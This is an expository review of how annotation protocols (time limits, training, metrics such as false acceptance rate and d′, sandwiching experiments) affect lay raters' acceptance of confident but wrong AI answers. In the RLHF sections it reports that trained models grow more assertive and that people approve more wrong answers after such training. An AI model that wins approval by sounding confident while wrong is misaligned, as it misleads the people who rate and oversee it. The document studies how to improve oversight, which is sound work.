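# Annotation protocols that reduce lay raters' acceptance of confident but wrong answers

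## Why lay raters approve confident wrong answers

An annotation protocol is the set of conditions under which people label an AI system's output: the time they have, the tools and information on their screen, the questions they answer, their training and their pay. Developers use the labels to train language models, and evaluators use them to compare models. Many of the labelers are lay raters, who have no expertise in the subject of the answer they are labeling.

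Lay raters tend to approve wrong answers that are fluent and assertive. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that they approve. An answer counts as wrong if its reference label marks it wrong, and that label comes from experts, careful raters without a time limit, or an automatic test. A protocol change can lower the false acceptance rate, but one that merely makes raters suspicious will also lead them to reject more correct answers. Which change is worth trying depends on why raters approve wrong answers.

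### How labels become a training signal

Developers usually train models on raters' judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, describe as still a popular method. They start with a model that has learned to imitate good example answers. Raters then score its answers one at a time, or compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict a numerical score for how much a rater would like a given answer to a question. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This procedure includes no fact-checking unless the raters do it themselves.

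For paired answers, developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose someone asks whether home-canned green beans are safe after the jars have spent 45 minutes in boiling water. Answer A is "Yes, boiling kills everything dangerous, and the beans will keep for a year." Answer B, which is correct, is "probably not", because beans are low in acid, the spores that cause botulism can survive boiling water, and the usual method is a pressure canner. Seven of ten lay raters choose A, which is clear and definite. A 70% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in favour of the wrong answer.

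The damage would be small if it were limited to beans, but it can spread because the reward model has to fit many comparisons at once. The winning answers across those comparisons may share a flat "yes" and a lack of hedging, in which case the reward model also gives a higher score to an answer about drug doses written in the same manner. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that people approved more wrong answers from a model after this kind of training.

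Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for the bias by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the hedge preceded the correct answer, the models' accuracy in identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. The experiment did not trace the bias back to particular raters. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay rather than an empirical study, attributes the bias to raters who penalise admissions of doubt. Reward models can also exaggerate people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found in a direct comparison that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did.

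### Four causes of false acceptance

The seven raters who chose the wrong answer about the beans may not have tried to check it. They may have had nothing to check it against, or lacked the knowledge to judge what they found. Or the firm tone may have persuaded them. These causes often occur together, but a remedy for one may not fix another.

Lack of effort is the most familiar reason. Checking a fact takes longer than noticing that a text reads well, and a rater on a flat fee earns the same either way. Written instructions may not help. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research finding that crowdworkers on small tasks tend not to read complex guidelines. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many protocols never state the criteria for a good answer, and even experts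 sometimes judge the quality of citations lazily. The obvious things to try are more time, a compulsory check or pay for accuracy.

Thinking harder will do little for a willing rater who sees only a question and an answer. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 cases on Indian contract law, including a change in the rules on when a court will order someone to carry out a contract. High-confidence errors occurred in 6.7% of cases for ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied the old rules while rating its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. A statement of a superseded rule can read exactly like a statement of the current one, so the rater needs the amended text to tell them apart.

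Even with that text in front of them, people who have never read a statute may not know which provision governs the case or whether an exception applies. They lack knowledge, so they need training, expert help or a way to break the question into parts they can judge. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who go to court without a lawyer are the most likely to get a wrong answer from a model and the least able to notice it. Most ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could spot errors in subjects they knew, while one went by whether the answer had a "weird way to say it". Experts' knowledge also varies by topic. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases in which an AI judge had disagreed with them and given its reasons. They switched to the model's verdict significantly more often when the topic was only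 near their expertise than when it was at the centre, though they stood by their own verdict about equally often in both cases (15–17% of the time).

That leaves raters to judge by style. Among people, a confident manner is some evidence of knowledge, so it is not foolish for a rater to rely on it, but a language model can sound confident without knowing the answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment that added hedges to an AI partner's messages only on the turns where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed (79% to 74%, not a significant difference). Placing the hedges this way required knowing which turns were wrong. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 fell on correct turns, and no difference in acceptance was significant.

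### Assertiveness and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the standard demonstration that style distorts factual judgments. Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models of that period, such as Falcon 40B and Cohere's Command. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, and a separate group marked each answer for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

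Inattention does not explain the result. The researchers inserted answers that belonged to a different question, and raters scored these below the genuine ones more than 97% of the time. Raters also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although a true statement is still true when it answers the wrong question. Their general impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its facts. Raters also agreed far less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), which the researchers attributed to the greater effort of checking facts.

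In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the models' answers. Using instructions that the raters could not see, they told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously and as if unfamiliar with the topic. With another pair of instructions, they asked for complex or simple language. A third group of raters confirmed that the assertiveness and complexity had changed as intended. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers labelled a subset of answers themselves and treated these labels as "expert".

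Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the authors did. The gap grew when answers were assertive and shrank when they were cautious. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the authors found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score, but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more assertive.

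The paper's weak point is its reference labels, which cover 300 examples for each type of error. The people who set them had also designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that the labels are not strictly unbiased. They were not specialists in the subjects of the answers, so the gap between them and the crowdworkers probably has more to do with care in checking than with expertise. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. This evidence is thin because the two models differ in many other ways.

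### Lay and expert ratings of factual answers

The most direct comparison between lay raters and subject experts comes from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, already an old model, answer 150 patient questions from an online health service. (NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) Four physicians rated each answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Then 96 lay participants, who did not know where the answers came from, each read ten answers and said whether they were valid. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the answers written by doctors.

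The 87% is not quite a false acceptance rate. An answer with three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" fell into the low-accuracy group, so some answers there were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians may also have been harsh. Three of the four later rated answers knowing which came from an AI, and they scored the AI's answers well below the doctors'. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. Still, lay participants' approval differed by only eight points between the answers the physicians judged more accurate and those they judged less accurate.

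*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a newer survey, offers contrary evidence. It showed 115 lay people 15 short chatbot exchanges about common complaints such as heartburn, a rash or a child's fever, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that a given piece of bad advice was accurate, and tone made little difference. The survey is a weak test of tone, because it did not vary tone independently of accuracy and participants found the chatbots confident however the answers were phrased. The accuracy labels were also set without a clinician. The low acceptance rates are harder to dismiss. One possible reason for them is that many adults know something about heartburn and fevers, and that errors written deliberately for a study are easier to spot than those a model makes unintentionally.

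Current models make fewer errors, which makes false acceptance harder to measure. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 patient questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three models, while the lay ratings were similarly favourable for all three. But the physicians rated accuracy and possible harm, whereas the lay people rated trustworthiness and ease of understanding. The physicians also flagged almost no invented facts. The study suggests that lay raters miss differences in quality, but it doesn't show how often they would accept a serious error.

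Lay raters also differ from trained ones when judging emotional support, which is less objective. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked both groups to look for replies that endorse a distressed person's interpretation of events. A majority vote of lay raters caught 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters identified. Kumar and colleagues likewise found crowdworkers less reliable than both experts and language models at judging empathic communication. Neither result concerns false statements of fact.

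Experts are an imperfect standard too. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with screened experts on general prompts. Even on the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, though, the two experts on an item disagreed with each other half the time. An AI judge would not be a neutral substitute either, since all three that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts. Experts can still agree on which answers are better when the difference in quality is large. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had three doctors compare ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about medicines with physicians' answers, without telling them which was which. The doctors had one, four and 23 years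 of experience, and all three found factual errors more often in the chatbot's answers.

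## How to measure whether a protocol brings lay raters closer to experts

A study of a protocol compares labels from lay raters who use it with labels from similar raters who don't, and checks both sets against the reference labels. Four measures summarise the result.

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that raters label correctly, by approving a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.
- The false acceptance rate is, as before, the share of wrong answers that raters approve.
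- The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that raters reject.
- The share of the gap closed is (protocol accuracy − unaided lay accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided lay accuracy). It is 0% when a protocol changes nothing, 100% when it brings lay raters level with experts, and negative when it makes them less accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly. Unaided lay raters, lay raters under two protocols, and experts then approve or reject each answer.

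| Raters | Right answers approved (of 70) | Wrong answers approved (of 30) | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 63 | 18 | 75% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Protocol A | 49 | 9 | 70% | 30% | 30% | −26% |
| Protocol B | 63 | 9 | 84% | 30% | 10% | 47% |
| Experts | 67 | 3 | 94% | 10% | 4% | 100% |

The false acceptance rate alone can't distinguish the two protocols, because both halve it. With protocol A, raters approve 9 fewer wrong answers but reject 14 more right ones, which lowers their accuracy overall. With protocol B, they reject no additional right answers, and the 19-point accuracy gap between lay raters and experts shrinks by 9 points, or 47%.

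Signal detection theory gives a way to describe the difference. It splits a rater's performance into sensitivity, written d′, and a criterion, written c. Sensitivity is how far apart right and wrong answers look to the rater, and the criterion is where the rater draws the line between them. If H is the share of wrong answers rejected, F is the share of right answers rejected, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

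d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A lower c means that a rater rejects answers more readily. Unaided raters in the example have a d′ of 1.03 and a c of 0.77. Under protocol A, d′ is 1.05 and c is 0, so the raters reject more answers but are no better at telling right from wrong. A developer could probably get the same result by telling unaided raters to reject whenever they are in doubt. Under protocol B, d′ rises to 1.81, compared with 3.00 for the experts.

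*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pure shift of this kind, though in five language models rather than people. Each model checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and some recommendations came with an account of how carefully an assistant had verified them. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors on average, whatever the account. But as the account grew longer, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Researchers looking only at accuracy would have seen a decline, but not that the models still caught errors as well as before.

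Accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If 50 of the 100 answers were wrong and the raters behaved exactly as before, unaided accuracy would be 65% and protocol A's would still be 70%, a gain of five points instead of a loss of five. Protocol A raises accuracy when fewer than 60% of the answers are right and lowers it when more are. An experiment with an even split of right and wrong answers can therefore favour a protocol that would make raters less accurate on the output of a good model.

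Making raters more suspicious, as Protocol A does, can still be worthwhile if approving a wrong answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (14/9), which is plausible for advice about drug doses. It doesn't help when raters pick the better of two answers, because distrusting both equally doesn't change the choice. If one of the two is right and the other wrong, the only thing to measure is how often raters prefer the wrong one.

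### Higher accuracy without better judgment

Raters can also become more accurate by using a model's knowledge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested what people could do with an unreliable assistant. Its design, called sandwiching, uses tasks on which a model does better than lay people but worse than experts. The lay people work with the model without expert help, and the researchers use expert answers only to score the lay people's answers afterwards.

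The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, which asks about short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question on QuALITY, too little time to read the story. They could question the model however they liked before choosing an answer.

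| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, depending on the prompt | 57.2–65.6% | 59.2–66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than people alone or the model alone. They closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY, whereas copying the model's best answers would have closed 26% and 41%.

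The experiment had results from only four people on each task. The researchers had dropped a fifth person from each group for scoring far above the others unaided (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because the design requires people who know less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible when supervising a model on questions with unknown answers. Participants were also overconfident on MMLU, where they were right 81% of the time on the answers where their combined vote was most certain.

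Bowman and colleagues described how participants cross-examined the model. Some asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, and some put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same transcripts that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.52 messages before a correct answer and 5.60 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none. This is not what we would expect if cross-examination had produced the gain, since longer conversations should then have helped. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports a wider difference in a replication with a stronger model, with 3.61 messages before a correct answer and 5.80 before a wrong one.

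Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it. People take longer on hard questions and get them wrong more often, so careful cross-examination of the model could produce the same pattern.

The strategy could not have worked on QuALITY, because participants hadn't read the stories and so couldn't already know the answers. The average number of messages was almost the same before right answers (4.53) and wrong ones (4.54). Participants' notes describe checking the model's answers by asking for a quotation and then finding it in the text.

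People who defer to a model only when they don't know the answer can score higher than either they or the model would alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose people know the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, and know which 40. They guess on the other 60 and get 15 right, so alone they score 55%. A model gets 65% of each group right, which is 26 of the 40 and 39 of the 60. If people answer the 40 themselves and copy the model on the rest, they score 40 + 39 = 79% without assessing any of the answers they copied. They reject the model's 14 errors on the questions they know but accept its 21 errors on the others, so their false acceptance rate is 21 out of 35, or 60%.

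If the same people use a better model, one that correctly answers every question they can answer themselves and errs on only 5 of the other 60, they score 95%, the same as the model alone. Their accuracy rises by 16 points, but they now accept all of the model's errors. The strategy works only while people know answers that the model gets wrong, so they can add less as the model's factual accuracy improves.

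For this reason, Recchia and colleagues want tests of a protocol to include a baseline of plain deference, which means approving every answer unread. In the example with protocols A and B, this baseline would score 70%, the same as protocol A. If the model were right 97% of the time, the baseline would score 97%. The experts in the table would score only about 95.5%, because they would still wrongly reject about 4% of the right answers and approve a tenth of the wrong ones. As the model improves, overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of whether raters catch its mistakes, so it becomes more important to report the false acceptance rate separately.

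### Experts as a yardstick

All these measures treat the reference labels as the truth, and the labels come from different sources. MMLU has an answer key. Chen and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they knew which recommendations were wrong. For a long answer to an open question, expert opinion may be the only reference, and a false acceptance rate measured against expert opinion is not comparable with one measured against an answer key.

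Experts often disagree even about facts. In *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI answers about the news, expert evaluators' agreement on whether claims were true was 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Top-tier experts had to settle the final labels. One disputed claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could reasonably differ over how much evidence "most" requires.

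Settling disputes this way works less well for matters of professional judgment. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) describes experts who rated AI replies about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes aligning their use of the scale, but still agreed too little for the ratings to support consequential decisions. On the boundaries dimension, one expert scored 92% of the replies as 2, while another spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. The paper attributes this to a firm view of what an AI must disclaim, rather than to confusion about the instructions. It covers only one panel, but more training in the scale would not have resolved that difference.

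Disagreement among experts limits how good a standard their labels can be. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) cites 80% agreement among more than 5,000 human judgments in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. If two experts choose between two options and make errors independently and at the same rate, 80% agreement means that about 11% of each expert's labels are wrong.

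If the reference labels for the 100 answers contain random errors at that rate, 34 answers are labelled wrong, but 7 of those are right. A rater who never made a mistake would approve those 7 and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 21%. Random errors affect the share of the gap closed less, because they pull every accuracy figure towards 50% by the same proportion, so protocol B still closes 47%. The experts whose accuracy sets the top of the scale must be different people from those who set the reference labels, since otherwise their accuracy is 100% by definition. The measure also becomes unstable when lay raters are nearly as good as experts. If the gap is two points, for example, a one-point gain closes half of it.

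Errors that experts and lay raters share are more harmful than random ones. If a polished falsehood fools both, it counts as a correct approval and is left out of the false acceptance rate. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, give a reason to expect this. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Some saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. They told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had, and each teacher then gave their own mark.

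When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had set it ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average. Labelling the mark as the AI's increased this error by 22%. When the mark was too generous, the error was larger, at 1.8 to 1.9 points, but the label made no significant difference. A checklist told the teachers which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out and their errors came from deference rather than a lack of knowledge. The study doesn't show how the same teachers would handle real, ambiguous work, where they might rely more on the AI or more on themselves. It does suggest that experts who set reference labels should not see an AI's verdict first.

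Some people recruited as experts may lack the relevant expertise. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Workers on the recruitment site Prolific who had listed "English language" as a skill got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for workers who had not. The seven linguistics students Hartmann picked locally got 80.8%, but their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant. Hartmann suspects that the site's category didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. A study that compared lay raters with these self-declared experts would have found that the experts were no more accurate.

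Hartmann set the reference labels personally, and a colleague's labels agreed closely with them (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, some of the annotators' "errors" exposed a flaw in the instructions, which counted "everyone" and "no one" as plural although many people sensibly read them as generic. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, and only one of the 73 human annotators beat it. On a task like this, experts are no longer the most accurate, and a lay rater who moved towards the typical expert would move away from the better answers.

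### The argument for better protocols

A developer who relies on lay raters with a better protocol, instead of hiring experts for every label, needs four premises:

1. Some false acceptance comes from causes that a protocol can change.
2. The change helps raters reject wrong answers more than it makes them reject right ones.
3. The gain holds on questions that need expertise.
4. The gain lasts when the developer trains a model on the resulting labels.

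On some tasks, lay raters fail mainly because they don't know the subject, and more time, higher pay or a new screen layout won't teach it to them. Bowman and colleagues found that participants occasionally accepted confident false claims because they knew too little about the topic and had few ways to check. On other tasks, the procedure causes the errors. In QuALITY, for example, raters had five minutes to read stories that take 15 to 30, and people without that limit do far better. Few studies separate these causes, so it is hard to say how much of the false acceptance in ordinary labelling a better procedure could remove.

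The second premise is at risk if most interventions turn out like protocol A. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, on logic questions from the US law school admission test and on the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again. Some saw a warning to verify the advice, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and some got guidance that left them to work out the recommended answer themselves. These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the warning improved people's ability to choose between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions.

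People can become more discerning without becoming much more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports on a course that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. This imbalance could easily have led them to call everything fake, but their d′ rose by 0.36 and their criterion did not shift significantly. Spotting a fake picture is a different skill from spotting a false claim, so the result does not show that similar training would help raters judge answers.

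Evidence for the third premise is thinner, partly because of how researchers choose their questions. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out questions that required specialist knowledge, so that an ordinary person could reason towards the answer. Recchia and colleagues included such questions in a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, covering medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. Access to outside information does not always solve the problem. In the main experiment, participants who searched the web also grew more confident in the model's wrong answers, and the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, were written so that non-experts would get them wrong even with a search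 engine.

The measures above don't show whether a gain survives training, because they describe raters judging a fixed set of answers, and training changes the answers. Raters using Protocol B still accept 9 of the 30 wrong answers, and training a model on their labels does not discourage errors of that sort. Suppose training removes exactly the 21 errors that raters reject. The new model makes 9 errors instead of 30, a large improvement, but raters accept all 9. Their false acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 100%, although they judge just as they did before.

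The outcome could be worse than that, since training may also produce new errors that resemble the ones raters let through. Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved more wrong answers after RLHF points to this risk. Bowman and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' answers, so their experiment cannot show whether this happens. A direct test would be to train one model on labels from the old protocol and another on labels from the new one, then have experts who saw neither set of labels count each model's errors.

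## Giving raters more time

The simplest change to a protocol is to give raters more time. This needs no new tools, and it should help if raters approve wrong answers because they are rushed. Wen and colleagues, for instance, allowed their raters between three and ten minutes per question. But a developer can change the time in several ways, and they don't all have the same effect.

- A higher time limit lets raters take longer but doesn't make them.
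- A minimum time stops raters from submitting a label too soon. It keeps the answer on their screen, though they may be looking at something else.
- A forced delay makes raters wait before the answer appears. It lengthens the task without giving them any longer to examine the answer.
- Chosen time is how long raters take when nobody interferes. It is something to measure rather than a change to the protocol.

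None of these makes checking less tedious, though *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that people accepted more of an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting one meant extra work.

### Chosen time and assigned time

Labelling platforms usually record how long each label took, so slow labels can be compared with fast ones. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016), crowdworkers judged whether 30 documents were relevant to a search. Those who finished in under 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds per document, were less than 80% accurate. A minimum time would have screened out people who clicked at random, but completion time was otherwise a poor guide to quality.

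Labels that take longer can be more accurate even if the extra time isn't the reason. Suppose careful raters take 60 seconds and catch 70% of wrong answers, while careless raters take 20 seconds and catch 40%. Making the careless raters stay on the page for 60 seconds might not help, because they could still be careless. Conversely, raters spend longer on hard items and still get many of them wrong, so labels that take longer can look less accurate even if every rater would do better with more time.

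Real data show both patterns. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), workers who spent longer were more accurate on some items, less accurate on others and no different on the rest. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports accuracy of roughly 60% to 75% at every response time, whether or not people had seen a language model's answers. The lack of a clear trend could mean that time doesn't matter or that the two biases cancel out.

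Randomly assigning raters and items to 20 or 60 seconds solves the problem because it spreads careful raters and hard items evenly between the two conditions on average. Any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the extra time.

### When time can replace expertise

The clearest evidence that more time helps comes from *QuALITY*, a reading test that Bowman and colleagues later used. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers answer the same four-option questions under two conditions. Timed readers studied the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. They were right 48.2% of the time. Untimed readers read the whole text, answered all 20 questions about it and were right 91.2% of the time.

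The untimed readers' answers helped to set the reference labels, which inflates their measured accuracy. But when three new readers, whose answers had played no part in the labels, answered each of 367 questions, their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time. The untimed readers were also no more skilled than the timed ones, since both groups came from the same 45 people, who had passed a reading test that 70% of applicants failed.

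The gap between timed and untimed accuracy is still larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because the question writers earned a bonus for each question that most timed readers missed and most untimed readers got right. The gap also narrowed with practice, as timed accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because readers got better at searching.

Giving raters moderately more time may help little. With five minutes per question and no model, Bowman and colleagues' participants did about as well as Pang and colleagues' readers did in 45 seconds. The two studies used different people and questions, so this could be a coincidence. But it would make sense if extra time helps only once people have enough to read the story, which is all the "experts" on this task had done.

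GPQA, the graduate-level science test, is a harder case. Rein and colleagues (2023) gave its questions to skilled non-experts, who had unrestricted web access and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. They got 34% right, compared with 65% for experts in the subject and 25% for guessing. Although they had at least 40 times as long as the timed readers of QuALITY, their gain over guessing was less than a quarter of the experts'.

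This doesn't show how much the 30 minutes added, because no group had less time. The questions were also written to be hard to look up, so most specialist questions should be easier. In both studies, people answered questions themselves instead of rating a model's answer. Rating could be easier, because a proposed answer gives the rater something specific to check, or harder, because a fluent argument for the wrong option may persuade them.

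The contrast between the tests suggests that time can replace expertise when raters can find the missing information and recognise it. They can probably do both with official advice on canning beans. But on a GPQA question, a rater may find the right textbook page and still not know which equation applies.

### Time and deference to an AI

Raters also have to resist anchoring on the answer they are shown. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first suggestion one sees, and moving away from it takes effort. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time helps. They trained 47 crowdworkers to predict whether a student would pass a class from facts such as past failures and absences. The crowdworkers then made 36 predictions with advice from a simple statistical model that they were told was 85% accurate.

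Each participant completed four blocks in random order, with 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student, and couldn't move on early. The researchers reversed the model's advice on eight cases it had got right. Participants accepted this false advice 52% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 33% of the time when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the model about 10% of the time however long they had, so the extra time did not make them more suspicious in general.

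The result is based on fewer than 100 judgments of false advice at each time limit, and on errors that were unusually easy to catch. In the cases where the researchers reversed the model's advice, the student's record pointed towards the right answer. In seven of the other 28 cases, the model's own advice was wrong. Even if all the disagreements in those 28 cases had been about these seven, participants would have caught only about 40% of the model's own errors.

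A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. The researchers trained a weaker model that lacked three facts the participants could see, so the participants had a real chance to correct it. The table covers the cases where the model was wrong and its confidence was low.

| Condition | Seconds per case | Wrong predictions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the model's advice | 17.5 | 36.4% |
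| Saw the advice, with extra time on low-confidence cases | 25 | 37.5% |
| The same, and told that confidence was low | 25 | 43.8% |
| Never saw the advice | 25 | 61.8% |

Extra time alone made a difference of about one point, while hiding the advice made a difference of 24 points with the time held constant. Accuracy across all cases, right and wrong, was 61.0% to 61.9% in the groups that saw advice and 61.9% in the group that saw none. The warning about low confidence seems to have helped, but no group received it without the extra time, so it may have worked only in combination.

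Cutting raters' time may do more harm than extending it does good. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles and put some of them under time pressure. People who saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision over-relied on it more than people who received other kinds of help, but only under time pressure. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the researchers switched the timer on and off, and people who had worked under pressure changed their behaviour little when it was lifted. Raters used to a tight deadline may therefore keep working the same way after a developer relaxes it.

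### Evidence with language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned time limits to people judging language models' answers. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) studied how well people find errors in such answers, but it varied answer length and did not control reading time. Longer answers took longer to read, so the study can't separate the effect of time from the effect of length.

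The closest experiment, reported in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), asked 393 people to decide whether a town should accept a company's offer over polluted water and to write an essay defending their decision. They had seven documents of mixed reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write. Some could consult GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for all or part of that time. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about which sources to trust.

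| Access to GPT-4o | Score, 10 minutes | Score, 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |

The extra 20 minutes helped people much more if they started without the model. Those who had it from the start made almost no additional arguments of their own when they had more time. People with 30 minutes and constant access were also worse at judging which documents to trust than people without the model (34.0% correct against 44.3%).

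Participants were randomly assigned to whether and when they had access to the model, but it isn't clear from the paper that they were also randomly assigned to 10 or 30 minutes. Writing an essay is also a different task from approving an answer. Still, raters are in much the same position as the participants who had the model from the start, because they see the model's answer before they have thought about the question. If the pattern carries over, extra time will help raters less than QuALITY suggests.

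A forced delay could even backfire if it comes before the answer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before GPT-4o began each reply. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies as more thoughtful than those who waited 2 seconds (about 6.1 against 5.8 out of 7), although the same model had written them. Ratings of trust didn't change significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five described using the time productively. The study didn't test whether anyone missed an error, but a developer who wants raters to slow down should probably show the answer first and delay the submit button.

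### One slow label or several fast ones

Giving raters more time also means collecting fewer labels per hour. A rater produces 20 labels an hour at three minutes per answer and 60 at one minute. With the shorter time, the developer could cover three times as many answers in the same number of hours, or collect three labels for each answer and take a majority vote.

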